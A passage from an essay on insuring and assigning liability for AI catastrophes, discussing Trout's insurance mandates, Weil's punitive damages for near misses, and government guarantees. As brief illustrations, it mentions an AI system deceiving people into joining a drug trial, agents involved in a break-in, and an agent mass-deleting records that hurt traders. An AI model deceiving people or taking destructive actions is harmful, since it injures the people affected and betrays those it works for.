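Shared liability alone seems to have achieved less. Congress amended the Act in 1975 so that every operator had to contribute after a major accident at any American plant. In theory, this gave operators good reason to check on one another, but they organised to do so only after Three Mile Island. Trout sees this as evidence that a bill after a disaster has less influence than a yearly premium. The accident itself must also have had some effect, and with only one such industry to study, nobody can separate that effect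 from the effect of the financial incentives.

### Who should bear a catastrophe

In later work, Trout expects insurers to do more to reduce risk when they have a few large policies instead of many small ones, when one loss could threaten their survival, and when they specialise in the industry they cover. He also prefers strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might resist better safety standards because they would make its other customers look careless.

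He therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement for developers and deployers. He expects that if coverage limits were around $100 million and many exclusions were allowed, insurers would sell cheap policies and wait to learn the risks from claims. He would require insurance only for the few most advanced developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion in coverage for specified catastrophes, which the policy could not exclude, and none could use an insurer it owned alone.

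Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. But Trout expects no insurer would sell cover above about $500 million. The developers would have to form a mutual, or the government would have to force insurers into a pool like ANI.

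Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could judge an individual developer's risk accurately. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would make developers pay more for doing more of a dangerous activity. Such a premium would discourage rapid deployment, but it would not reward developers for testing their models more carefully.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil objects more strongly to the cap. He agrees that developers should be strictly liable and carry insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough money to self-insure. But he argues that a cap on liability leaves the public to bear the worst risks. He accepts that a cap might make sense for nuclear power, where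 regulators know how to make a plant safe. Nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so he wants developers to have every reason to find out.

Trout answers that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so a cap well above a developer's assets, with insurance up to the cap, would be an improvement. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would produce any extra care. But he estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so most of a $200 billion liability would be uninsured unless the industry or the government provided the rest.

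### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes to make developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for that risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that using the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

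Punitive damages can cover losses too large for insurance only if near misses are common enough. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most insurance could pay, but with ten, they could cover one only ten times larger. If Trout's figure of $20 billion for the insurance limit is right, those disasters would be $20 trillion and $200 billion. Weil would consider requiring government approval for new models if near misses turned out to be rare.

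American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. The award in the drug trial is 200 times the harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules, and Weil and colleagues recommend wider use of punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Estimating the chance of a disaster that did not happen would be even harder. A jury considering the Hugging Face break-in would have to decide what the same agents might have done to a hospital or a power grid. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses earlier and with less evidence.

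Several American states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states, the threat of punitive damages would give the developer a strong reason to be careful, up to the point of bankruptcy, but would give its insurer no extra reason to check on it. A legislature that wanted both care by the developer and oversight by the insurer would have to let insurers cover these awards and require them to do so.

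### What a government guarantee does to the insurer

Governments often end up paying for disasters that insurers cannot cover. International nuclear liability rules combine at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from a group of countries, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). In the United States, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident and the operators together owe about the next $13 billion, before the government's part begins. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a similar scheme for AI, including its uses in health care and transport.

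A guarantee can persuade insurers to offer cover, but it can also remove their reason to prevent the loss, depending on which part of the loss they keep. In the earlier example, 1,000 deployers face a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion shared loss. One precaution would halve the chance of the fault, perhaps by testing each model update before customers use it. Another would halve the damage, perhaps by making half the customers keep separate backups. Either one would reduce society's expected loss by $5 million a year.

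| What the insurer pays | Its cost if one deployer loses $1 million | Its cost if all 1,000 do | Its yearly saving from halving the chance | Its yearly saving from halving the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $1 million | $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| The first $100 million | $1 million | $100 million | $500,000 | $0 |
| A tenth of every loss | $100,000 | $100 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
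| The first $100 million and a tenth of the rest | $1 million | $190 million | $950,000 | $500,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An insurer that pays only the first $100 million has reason to prevent the fault but not to limit how far the damage spreads, because even the smaller loss would cost it the full $100 million. An insurer that pays a tenth of every loss has reason to do both, but it loses most of its incentive to prevent ordinary accidents. Combining the two arrangements avoids the worst of each. Under all the guarantees, the insurer has much less reason to act than if it bore the whole loss, but an insurer without $1 billion could not bear the whole loss anyway.

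After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism or charge far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. A federal guarantee brought insurers back. Trout and colleagues call that guarantee a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. They suggest that a government backing AI insurance should ask for something in return, such as payment or compliance with security requirements.

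The terrorism programme also asks insurers to estimate their losses in hypothetical disasters, including a cyber attack that disables several cloud-computing platforms. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the American government run the same exercise for AI. This could be useful even if no guarantee followed, because Trout's historical cases suggest that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well if they have considered them beforehand, but very badly if they haven't.

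A government that covers the whole loss has to find another way to encourage care. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that it charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk, estimated by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. The fee would serve the same purpose as a risk-based premium, but the government would be the overseer, with no role for a private insurer.

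### Deployers' accidents and developers' catastrophes

A direct claim against insurers would add little to the supervision of the largest developers. Victims can usually identify these developers, and the developers can pay ordinary damages, so their insurers would face most small claims anyway. In a catastrophe, the victims' main difficulty would be that there was no money left to pay them.

The deployer in the deletion example is almost the opposite case. It may be hard to sue and unable to pay, but the $5 million loss is small enough for an insurer to cover. The deployer also controls much of the danger through the agent's permissions, which an insurer can check, though insurers tend to make less effort for small customers. Trout sees less need for insurers when the victims are a company's own customers, since they can go elsewhere. The traders were never the deployer's customers and did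 not have that option, so an insurer's influence would matter more to them.

Deployers' insurers can reduce the damage even from a shared fault. Separate backups and a rule that an agent must stop after deleting 100 records both protect the traders, whichever model makes the mistake. These insurers would find it much harder to influence the developer. If the developer's terms let each of the 1,000 deployers recover at most $2,400, an insurer that took over their rights could recover only $2.4 million of a $1 billion loss.

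A legislature could require deployers' insurers to pay ordinary claims in full and have the government share only the cost of widespread model failures. Insurers would then have a reason to blame the model for every large loss, so the government would need access to the agents' logs as well.
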